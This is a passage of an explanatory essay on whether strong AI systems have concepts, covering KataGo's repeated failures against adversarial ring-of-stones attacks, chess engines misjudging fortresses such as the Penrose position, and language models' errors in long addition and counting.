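This counts against part of Wu's explanation. If rings caused trouble only because convolutional networks pass information from neighbour to neighbour, the transformer should not have had the same trouble. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions aren't the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, because the program trains against an opponent with the same blind spots.

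The rest of the explanation still holds. Rings are just as rare in a transformer's training games. A transformer could also learn the stone-to-stone sum, which is simpler than the correct count in any type of network, but nobody in these studies tested whether it does. Wu had said before the experiment that a transformer might or might not have the problem. His editing test doesn't depend on the type of network, so there is still good evidence that rings trigger the failure in KataGo, though it is less clear than before why they do.

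A commenter on *Beyond the Board* who had also blamed convolutions withdrew that idea after the transformer result, and suggested that the newer attacks simply delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. The delay clearly matters, since longer traps need more search. But it can't easily explain the original failure, because Wu's edits removed the misjudgement by breaking the ring while keeping other tactical features of the position.

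Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a program that alternates the two was significantly less vulnerable to the cyclic adversary, whose average success rate had been 70%. Tseng and colleagues report that the program is still vulnerable.

KataGo itself has had transformer networks since 2026. The analysis service AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says that they produce significantly stronger analysis, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That may well be true of its customers' games, which will contain very few large rings. The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that switching to transformers alone has solved the problem.

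KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received two extra stones and more time so that the contest would be roughly equal. He won 2–1, apparently without using an attack of this kind.

### Does KataGo have the concept of a live group?

In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the attack as support for an old doubt about whether AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, "really and deeply understood Go". AlphaGo may have relied partly on a massive amount of data and might fail in strange positions. On a strong version of this view, Go programs have no concept of a live group, only a large stock of patterns that usually give the right answer.

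Alternatively, KataGo may have nearly the right concept, with a local fault. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, written in early 2023 before most of the repairs, says its author had been certain that Go programs would learn what liberties and live groups are, because Go has so few concepts and these are so basic. The author thought KataGo might have "one or two bugs" that training against adversaries could remove, or so many errors that someone could always train a new adversary to exploit another one.

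The repairs are a good test of these views. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat every earlier adversary and then lost to the next version of the same attack. If the fault were a single bug in how KataGo counts liberties on rings, training on enough rings should have removed it for large rings, small rings and rings with bamboo joints alike. Tseng and colleagues note that the differences between versions of the attack are subtle to humans and don't make it much harder or easier to defend against. It is also easy to tell a novice how to defend against all of them. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had compared such repairs to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge.

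But KataGo is hard to beat without rings, which we wouldn't expect if it had no concept of a live group. Partway through its training, the original adversary often won by capturing large groups that weren't rings when KataGo played without search, but this almost never worked at 4,096 visits. The later adversary that started from a version without rings could have learned a different attack, but it returned to rings. The editing test is also hard to explain if KataGo has no concept of a live group, because it judges nearly the same surrounded group correctly once the ring is broken.

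What KataGo learned from the repairs also helped it somewhat against new attacks. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing power against a repaired network than against the original. Pelrine needed more than 20 failed attempts before he could reproduce one of the later ring attacks by hand, although the larger ring took him only two. Wu had noticed early on that ring positions include many distinct tactical cases and that KataGo learned some more slowly than others. Training on enough varied examples might eventually cover them all, but in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

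Some of KataGo's competence with ordinary groups comes from outside its network. Go programs have occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was one move from capture, and they have trouble with ladders, a simple chase across the board that beginners learn early. Wu dealt with both problems by writing code that computes the answers and supplies them to the network as inputs. Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which one side can always win by connecting its stones whenever the opponent threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, the side with the guaranteed win lost 40% of the time. This result and the gift attack are evidence against a single isolated bug.

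The failure is narrow, but it isn't a single error that a few examples can correct. KataGo can tell which groups will live in almost every position that arises in normal play, but it lacks whatever lets a person who has understood one ring of stones recognise the danger in the next. Conceptual competence includes handling unfamiliar cases, and by that standard the versions of KataGo in these experiments didn't have the concept of a live group, even though they judged most groups better than any human could.

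## What do chess engines' failures on blocked positions show?

In chess, a fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, so the game is a draw even if that side has many more pieces. Chess engines have trouble with fortresses, much as KataGo does with rings of stones. The engines beat every human player, yet they often give a winning score to a position that a club player can see is drawn.

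### The Penrose position

The most famous example is a blocked position from the physicist Roger Penrose. According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*, his institute published it as a puzzle in 2017 and invited solvers to get in touch, hoping to scan the brains of the quickest.

White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, Black is 29 points ahead.

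However, Black's king, queen and rooks are packed together at the edge of the board behind a wall of pawns and can't move. Black's pawns can't move either, so Black can move only the bishops. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour. All three of Black's bishops are on dark squares and all four white pawns are on light ones, so the bishops can never capture a pawn. They also can't attack the white king if it moves only between light squares. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, the game is a draw.

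White can still lose by opening the wall. Two of White's legal moves capture a rook with a pawn, and another pushes a pawn, but all three let Black's pieces out. ChessBase India's *Chess position by Roger Penrose* points out that people can dismiss these moves immediately.

An engine instead tries out sequences of moves and replies, and estimates who is ahead at the end of each one. If the estimate depends mostly on material, Black is still 29 points ahead at the end of every sequence in which White keeps the wall closed. The draw only appears 100 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), which is far too deep for an ordinary search. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes Penrose as saying that the engine Fritz looked 20 moves ahead and rated Black as winning.

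Searching a bit deeper doesn't help, because the stronger side still can't make progress. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, used this to identify fortresses. In a winning position, an engine's estimate of the advantage tends to rise as it searches deeper and finds ways to make progress. In one fortress, the estimate from Rybka, a top engine at the time, stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. Estimates from Rybka and another engine, Houdini, also levelled off in all 12 textbook fortresses tested. The engines' output therefore contained evidence of a draw that the engines didn't use.

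Penrose's institute hoped the puzzle would reveal something about human insight. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a 2017 discussion among chess programmers, H. G. Muller was unimpressed and sketched a simple rule that would solve it. If a piece is blocked only by other pieces that can't move, it is stuck for good, and the engine should leave it out of the material count. In the Penrose position, this would leave Black with three bishops that all move on the same colour, which can't force checkmate. The rule is close to how a person reasons, and since any programmer could write it down, the engines' failure is evidence about how those engines work rather than about what computers can do in principle.

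### What AlphaZero learned from practice

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, could learn about fortresses by itself. The test used 53 positions, called the Penrose set: the original Penrose position and 16 variations on it, another Penrose position with a similar idea and 11 variations on that, and 24 others, nearly all of them blocked positions or fortresses. AlphaZero had to search each position and then judge whether it was a win, a draw or a loss. A separate Challenge set had 15 puzzles that each required a series of correct moves.

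Most of the experiments used a version of AlphaZero with a reduced training set-up, the "fast configuration", and a million visits per position.

| How AlphaZero trained | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of its games started from the test positions | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Games started from 36 random Penrose-set positions, tested on the other 17 | not tested | 88.24% |
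| Games started from everything except the original Penrose position and its variations, tested on those 17 | not tested | 11.76% |

(The Challenge percentages only work out if there were 17 items, so the researchers may have scored some puzzles as more than one.)

AlphaZero was tested on the same positions it had practised, so the jump from 3.64% to 96.23% shows only that its network can store the right answers. The jump is still impressive because nobody showed AlphaZero the solutions. It played the positions against itself and learned from the results that they were drawn.

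The tests on new positions are more informative. AlphaZero got 15 of 17 right when it had practised on closely related positions, and 2 of 17 when it hadn't. Even before the harder test, it had practised on Penrose's other position and two dozen others, most of them blocked. Someone who understood why those were drawn would have had little trouble with the original position.

Even AlphaZero's 15 out of 17 (88%) is less impressive than it looks, because 46 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set are draws. A program that always answered "draw" would score 87% on the full set. AlphaZero's score could mean that it understood when a blockade holds, or only that it had learned to call familiar-looking positions drawn.

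The seven positions that aren't draws would help to tell these apart. In Penrose's other position, for instance, Black has several bishops. Removing one lets Black's king escape and Black wins, while removing a different one lets White win. A player with the concept of a fortress should notice both changes, but the published percentages combine these positions with the draws.

Always answering "draw" would also have scored 88% in the harder test, where AlphaZero scored 12%. So AlphaZero didn't even carry over a tendency to call blocked positions drawn. It seems to have learned about families of positions, much as KataGo learned to handle the particular ring attacks in its training. But it trained on only 36 positions, and thousands of varied fortresses might have taught it something more general.

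The 3.64% also understates what AlphaZero can do. The full configuration, which took about a week to train instead of a day, scored 41% on the Penrose set with the same million visits, and 45% with 100 million. On the Challenge set it scored 30% with 100 million. More training therefore seems to have helped much more than more search. (Part of the jump may come from the scoring, which accepted estimates within either 0.25 or 0.1 of the right value on a scale from 0 to 1.)

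Other engines did somewhat better. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 15 scored 57% on the Penrose set, and Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, scored 58%. Both solved over 99% of a set of difficult puzzles from the website Lichess, though partly because the puzzles' makers had used Stockfish to check the solutions.

Stockfish's mistakes on the variations look systematic. When Zahavy and colleagues left Black only one of the three bishops in the original Penrose position, Stockfish correctly called it a draw, but with two bishops it got the position wrong. The same thing happened when they replaced the black queen with a rook. The extra bishop makes no difference, since it moves on the same colour as the first and is just as powerless against the white pawns. Stockfish seems to have weighed Black's extra material against signs of a draw, and enough material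 outweighed those signs. The researchers used a browser version weaker than the full engine, so a longer search might have corrected some of these answers.

### Two engines with almost the same rating

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. It evaluates positions with a large neural network and searches relatively few of them. Stockfish uses a much smaller network and searches far more positions, over 500 million a second on the best hardware, according to the Stockfish team's announcement of version 18.

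Despite this difference, the two are about equally strong. In a match Rebel reported in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 led 508.5 to 494.5 after 1,003 games, a rating difference of about 5 Elo points. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, puts them 13 points apart in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, and that gap is within the margin of error.

Chess engines can disagree completely about a fortress. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a tournament game in which Leela, using a transformer network they had trained, was losing to Stockfish and built one. Stockfish rated the position +7 in its own favour after examining 11 billion positions, and its rating stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A rating of +3 corresponds to a more than 99% chance of winning, but the game was drawn.

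Monroe and Chalmers later gave a position from this game to a larger network of theirs. Without any search, it put 93% of its probability on the only move that draws and estimated the chance of a draw at 76%.

Another of their examples is a better test of a concept because it changes one relevant detail. In a different game against Stockfish, Leela pushed a pawn to trap a white rook. The larger network also preferred this move, giving it a probability of 37%, and estimated Black's chance of winning at 40%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that the trap depended on, these figures fell to 5% and 17%, even though Black was now better off in material. If the network had just been counting pieces, its estimate of Black's chance of winning should have gone up.

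The people who built the networks chose these examples to support their point. The examples show that the networks can recognise some blocked positions and trapped pieces, but not how often they do. Older versions of Leela were less successful. In a 2021 study that Zahavy and colleagues discuss, even the best of several Leela networks failed on some fortresses after a million visits, and it sometimes found the right move while misjudging the position. The LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* says flatly that Leela does no better than Stockfish on these positions, but the tournament games contradict this, at least for the transformer version.

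Stockfish also handles some positions better than Leela. Plaskett's puzzle is a composed position in which White wins through a long series of surprising moves, including a knight sacrifice. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave both engines a corrected version. Stockfish 14 found the forced checkmate in 24 minutes. Leela had not found it after examining 60 million positions, because it spent over 92% of its search on a different first move. Once the researchers gave it the right first move, it found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, about a hundredth of the number Stockfish needed from the same position. Leela's failure looks more like the result of dropping a good move too early than of lacking a concept. Still, nobody could have predicted from the engines' ratings which would solve Plaskett's puzzle and which would build a fortress.

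More recent versions still differ. The Spectator Australia describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress that Stockfish didn't recognise. The game was drawn after 132 moves, although Stockfish won the match.

Stockfish may since have improved at evaluating fortresses. The Stockfish team says that version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. Its network trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network, so it could have learned to evaluate fortresses more as Leela does. But the team doesn't mention fortresses in its announcement, and a 44-point gain could easily come from other improvements.

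### Does it matter if fortresses are rare?

Many engine programmers think detecting fortresses isn't worth the effort. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing many games against the existing version, and a commenter on *Generalisation isn't actually that important* says detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code.

A programmer called Evert argued in *Penrose Puzzle* that an engine defending a fortress usually plays it correctly without recognising it, because the search finds that moves that open the fortress lose quickly. He thought recognition would only help an engine steer towards or away from a fortress, and that this happened too rarely to justify the time spent checking. Muller countered that an engine could check for stuck pieces very quickly.

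An older change to Stockfish gives a rough idea of how much an engine gains from judging fortresses better. When one side was far ahead in material, Stockfish judged positions with a quick hand-written formula instead of its neural network, and the formula was bad at fortresses. *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* describes a change that made Stockfish switch to the network sooner when the pieces were only shuffling back and forth. In three tests totaling nearly 140,000 games, the win and loss counts imply a gain of roughly 1 to 2 Elo points. That was enough for the developers to accept the change, but it is far less than the 44 points between versions 18 and 19.

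So the programmers are probably right about ratings, at least until an opponent aims for blocked positions. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka by closing the position and offering sacrifices until the engine overreached. Such wins have become rarer as engines have improved, and chess engines look much harder to exploit this way than KataGo.

The mistake does the most harm when an engine can choose whether to enter a fortress. In a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai was losing to Arshak Petrosian and offered his queen for a knight. Taking the queen would let Hazai build a fortress, while declining it would leave Petrosian a slow but winning plan. Guid and Bratko report that every leading engine of their day took the queen. Petrosian took it too, so people can also fail to foresee a fortress.

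Players also use engines to analyse games, where a wrong evaluation does harm even if the engine would have played the right move. Someone preparing an opening may choose a line because Stockfish rates it +7, and then find that it can't be won.

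## Why do language models that prove theorems make mistakes in adding and counting?

Language models became much better at mathematics in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better. Months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the same tier. An OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Mythos had also each solved a longstanding problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

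Claude Fable 5 loses count of a row of identical items at around 317. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model from OpenAI, sometimes gets the wrong answer when it adds two 300-digit numbers. Models make these mistakes when they work without tools such as a calculator or a short program.

Language models that can prove theorems still make mistakes in counting and adding, which people learn long before they can prove anything. The pattern of these mistakes mostly points to a cause other than a missing basic concept.

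### What goes wrong in a long sum

In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts of the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They used 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro (with and without the ability to run code) and Gemma 3 27B. The grading was lenient, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the right number. Even so, every model that couldn't run code fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already made noticeable mistakes at 20 digits.

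Many of the mistakes were misalignments, where the model added the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum. A random answer would match one only about 0.002% of the time.

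Other errors were "close carry errors," which happen in a column whose total, including anything carried into it, is 9 or 10. A total of 10 is the smallest that carries a 1 to the next column, so 9 falls just short. A model that answers 10 + 19 with 39 has carried a 1 from a column that totals 9, and one that answers 11 + 19 with 20 has failed to carry from a column that totals 10.

Two types of error, misaligned numbers and close carries, account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

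The direction of writing helps explain the carrying errors. Pupils add from right to left, so they know what has been carried into a column before they write its digit. A model that writes the answer without intermediate steps starts at the left, so it has to work out whether the columns it hasn't written yet will produce a carry.

The misalignments are related to how models split numbers into tokens, the chunks in which they receive text. GPT-5's software cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78, whereas a person would write 12,345,678. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, so that no digits were left over. The size of the shift also matches the size of the tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to use three-digit tokens too, most often shifted a number by three places. Gemini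 and Gemma read one digit at a time and typically shifted it by one.

But models that read numbers one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues therefore suggest that longer tokens may help, and that mixed token lengths hide some of the benefit.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and never makes any other mistake. Its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then

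(1 − p)^n

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so about 19% of columns are close carries. (If a 1 comes in from the right, the pairs that matter add up to 8 or 9, and there are again 19.) A 100-digit sum therefore has about 19 close carries. If the model gets 1% of close carries wrong, it gets about 0.99^19 of such sums right, or 83%. At the same error rate, it would get 99.6% of two-digit sums right but only 15% of 1,000-digit sums.

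The model is equally accurate on each column however long the sum is, so it gets longer sums wrong more often only because they have more columns. A benchmark of ordinary school sums, which are short, would therefore barely reveal the weakness.

Bie and colleagues tested this idea on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They set p to match each model's overall error rate, then checked whether that value also predicted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The predictions often nearly matched the results, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely to fail on the last close carry in a sum.

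### Newer models make fewer mistakes

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested several newer models on 31 October 2026. Each model was given 20 sums at each of five lengths and 20 multiplications at each of six, with room to work through each problem before answering. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20 for some of the models.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits |
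|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The first three models also got every sum of 10 or 30 digits right. Their scores are much higher than those in the Google results, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because the Google researchers told models to write just the answer. A perfect score on 60 sums is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

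Some of the failures in the table happened because the model ran out of its 32,768-token allowance, not because it gave a wrong sum. At 1,000 digits, this caused 8 of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 failures and 17 of DeepSeek's 18. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out, and nothing distinguished GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers from its right ones.

GPT-6.1 Sol made three mistakes in 100 sums, which contained about 5,500 close carries in total. Even if all three were carrying errors, that is about one error per 1,800 close carries. They may not have been, because a single missed carry usually makes only a digit or two wrong, and the wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had from 1 to 637 wrong digits. Losing one's place in a sum can make hundreds of digits wrong.

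The multiplications also suggest that losing one's place is a large part of the remaining problem. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications plus a lot of adding, which is more work than a 300-digit sum. The three strongest models got every product right but still made mistakes on the sums. So the amount of arithmetic can't be the whole difficulty, and the length of the digit string probably matters more.

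*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, also found that models had improved at multiplication. In May 2025, no model was marked correct on the product of two nine-digit numbers. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got it right five times out of five. However, the 2025 answer key for that product was wrong because JavaScript had rounded the number, so the earlier score of zero may not be reliable.

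### How models add

Studies of the inner workings of language models have found that they add by combining many rough rules instead of following one procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call this a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule favours some answers over others. They classified one neuron, for example, as favouring results from 4 to 6. Bie and colleagues summarise the work as showing that several independent, flawed mechanisms together push the model towards the right answer. The research was mainly on Llama models that produced a short answer in a single step.

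Some of these mechanisms represent numbers as positions on a dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's distance along the helix tracks its size, and its position around the circle repeats at regular intervals. The models seem to add by rotating one number by the other, as on a clock. On a dial with ten marks, for instance, starting at 6 and moving forward 9 marks leads to 5, the last digit of 15.

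*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar split, in which one type of layer mostly estimates the size of the answer and another mostly computes remainders, which determine, for example, whether the answer is odd or even.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5. Combining the two gives 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, its reply describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own method of doing them.

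This doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept of addition. People who have the concept can add in different ways, and many estimate when they add in their heads. But the explanation is poor evidence of what the model did. A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to work out 36 + 59, but not a 100-digit sum, where nearly all the digits fall between those the estimate gives and the last one, and depend on the carries.

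In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how carries fail by having Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three 10-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems.

A shorter example from the same paper is 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14, and the units digits to 11. Measured in hundreds, the tens and units together come to 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Only the whole part carries over, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 651.

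Wen and colleagues propose that the network tracks the 1.51 as a continuous quantity with some noise, and then rounds down. They estimate that the noise is typically 0.05. That makes no difference at 1.51, because the nearest whole numbers are about half a unit away, but it would push 0.98 over 1 about a third of the time, making the model carry when it shouldn't. Qwen's errors do cluster where the amount is close to a whole number, and the formula accounts for about 80% of the variation in its error rate.

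This fits the close carries in the much larger models Google tested. When a model adds two numbers, the amount coming into a column from the right is between 0.9 and 1.1 exactly when the column to its right totals 9 or 10.

Qwen's arithmetic within each column seems sound. Wen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read quantities from the network's internal activity. The probes read the last digit of the column sum correctly 98.6% of the time. Combining this reading with the correct carry got 96% of the digits right, compared with 86% for the model's own answers. Combining the correct column sum with the carry read from the network got only 90.5% right, so the carry was the weaker part. These tests covered one small model, and a larger model that writes out its working may fail in other ways.

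### A missing concept or an unreliable procedure?

The strongest models' errors in addition look like slips in carrying out a procedure, since these models handle the same kind of column correctly nearly every time and only occasionally get one wrong. They can't have memorised the answers, because there are about 10^200 pairs of 100-digit numbers.

The evidence on smaller models is less clear. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared sums in which a carry runs through every column with sums whose digits merely suggest a long run of carries. For example, 5,555 + 4,445 carries in every column and comes to 10,000, while 5,554 + 4,445 never carries and comes to 9,999. Three versions of a model, from different stages of training, got 96.8% to 100% of the first kind right but only 65.6% to 73.8% of the second. The second kind should have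 been no harder if the model had worked column by column, so it may have relied partly on what sums with carries usually look like.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) has a better example of a missing concept. A very small model was trained on all two-digit sums, which cover all 200 combinations of two digits with or without an incoming carry, but it still failed on three-digit sums. Column addition uses the same rule in every column, so the model had learned to add two-digit numbers without learning how to add in general.

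Yet a small network can learn the individual steps. Mohsenvand took a model with 0.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which on its own got none of the sums in the comparison right, and trained it to work one column at a time. Ordinary software shows the model a carry and two digits, writes down its answer and moves on to the next column. For addition, there are only 242 possible inputs, because the carry is 1 or blank and each of the other two cells is a digit or blank (2 × 11 × 11). Mohsenvand checked them all, and proved that a model that gets all 242 right will add numbers of any length correctly, as long as the software works correctly.

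The proof depends on each step using only the input currently in view. If a step can also use earlier steps, as when a chatbot writes out its reasoning, no finite set of tests can guarantee that longer sums will be correct. In Mohsenvand's system, the software tracks the position in the sum, and the network only has to add the digits. Tracking the position may well be the difficult part for ordinary models.

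### Losing count

Counting identical items is an even simpler test of keeping one's place. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models how many items were in strings such as a, a, a, a. They lengthened the strings and found the length at which each model stopped giving the exact count more than half the time.

Every model whose counting limit could be determined eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Newer models are only a little better. Their median limit was 1.6 times that of models released in an earlier year, although they can read about 80 times as much text at once.

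Accuracy drops suddenly. A model with a limit of 100, for example, would typically go from over 80% correct to under 20% within about ten items. Most models also made an isolated mistake before they reached their limit.

The wrong answers are often round numbers or off by exactly 100, so they aren't random. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of the 47 mistakes it made past its limit, so it had kept track of the tens and units but lost a hundred. Models still made these errors when asked for the answer in words.

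The limit also depends on how the string is written. One leading model counted the letter a up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. A person who can count to 89 can do so whatever the separator, so this is the best evidence in the study that models lack a fully general ability to count. But across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the string, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in the limits, while the way of writing the string explained 6%.

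Dai and Fan tested 77 models both with and without reasoning before the answer. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning typically used over 200 times as many tokens. Individual models gained or lost a lot.

They suggest that reasoning doesn't help much because the items are identical. A model can write "17 so far", but nothing in the text marks which "a" was the seventeenth. A person with a pencil can avoid this problem by crossing items off. Reasoning helped 12 of 13 models when the task was to track objects that swapped places, where the model can refer back to each swap, and the limit rose by a median factor of 4.6.

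### The right count can be inside the network

A model can miscount even though its network has registered every item. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven somewhat older open models on counting the items in lists of 3 to 15. On one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time with ten items but only 5% of the time with 11, because it often gave a nearby even number instead. Llama's answers tended to be too low, and OLMo often gave one of a few numbers in the middle of the range.

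Tokenization helps to explain the misaligned sums but not these counting errors. All seven models counted random strings of letters and digits more accurately than common words, even though the random strings break into about four times as many tokens.

When the models gave a wrong answer, probes could still recover the correct count from the networks' activity 85% to 96% of the time. So Qwen's failure on lists of 11, though systematic, doesn't fit the definition of a missing concept. Qwen also has no trouble with lists of ten, which require the same concept. The problem seems to lie in turning the count into an answer.

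Long counts are partly similar. In six open models, Dai and Fan could read the number of items from the early layers. Past a model's counting limit, the signal in those layers kept rising with the true number, but more slowly, and the signal was no longer exact anywhere in the network. In the last layer, it fell as the number of items rose.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Dai and Fan also changed the networks' activity directly. They took the internal state for the last few items of one string and put it into a string of a different length. gpt-oss-20b then continued from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases. This worked less than half the time in two other models. At least some models therefore keep a running count, which is hard to explain if they have no concept of counting and just guess.

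The limit's importance for useful work is less clear. It correlates only weakly with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, so a good score on either is weak evidence that a model can count. The limit correlates better with the length of the tasks a model can complete, as the research group METR measures it, even after adjusting for general ability. But that result covers 24 models and came from a search through 66 benchmarks, and Dai and Fan don't claim that counting is necessary for long tasks.

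### Do tools solve the problem?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Bie and colleagues found that it still made mistakes when it didn't run code or when it miscopied the program's result.

A model also has to call a tool when it needs one and request the right calculation. Given four examples, Mohsenvand's small starting model requested an exact calculation in only 81% of the cases that needed one. Further training raised this to 99%, but the model still requested the wrong calculation in about 7% of word problems. Larger models are probably better at this.

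Counting can be harder to hand over to a tool. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a string of identical items into a tool, both started to make mistakes after a few hundred items. A program that reads the original text would avoid this problem, but a program that accurately counts the model's copy would still give the wrong total if the model had copied too many or too few items.

Arithmetic errors might not seem like a serious weakness if models can use tools to do the sums. Nobody thinks an accountant lacks the concept of addition because she uses a spreadsheet, and knowing when to use one takes some understanding. This is a good reply to anyone who says that models can't be trusted with arithmetic or don't know what addition is.

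Bie and colleagues accept that tools or extra training could probably fix addition, but they worry that developers can't build reliable general-purpose systems by repairing weaknesses one at a time as people discover them. KataGo's creator made such a repair when he added code for reading ladders. It didn't help with rings of stones, because nobody yet knew that rings were a problem.

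## Can a language model state a concept correctly and fail to apply it?

OpenAI's GPT-4o can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines of a verse rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. But when researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model states a concept correctly but fails to apply it. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, which had façades with nothing behind them. They consider this combination of answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". A model that drops a carry in a 100-digit sum may just have failed to keep track of the digits, but that explanation is less convincing for an error in a few lines of verse.

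### Why exams work for people

A teacher can't ask a pupil about every poem that might be a haiku. A few questions are enough because people misunderstand haikus in a limited number of ways. If a pupil thinks the lines should have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, all of the pupil's haikus will be wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues turn this idea into a formal definition. Let X be the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each text in X that it counts as valid and 0 to the others. Only one interpretation, g, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, including the wrong ones. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of texts for which

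if f is in H, and f(x) = g(x) for every x in S, then f = g

So a person who gets every question in the keystone set right must have the correct interpretation of the whole concept.

Suppose people had only three ideas of what a haiku is: a 5-7-5 poem, a 5-8-5 poem, or any poem with three lines. A teacher could show them a 5-8-5 poem and ask whether it is a haiku. Only people with the right idea would say no, so this one question is a keystone set. A language model that accepts both 5-7-5 and 5-6-5 poems would also say no and pass, because the question isn't designed to catch a mistake that people never make.

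A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. An exam designed for people is therefore sure to be a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

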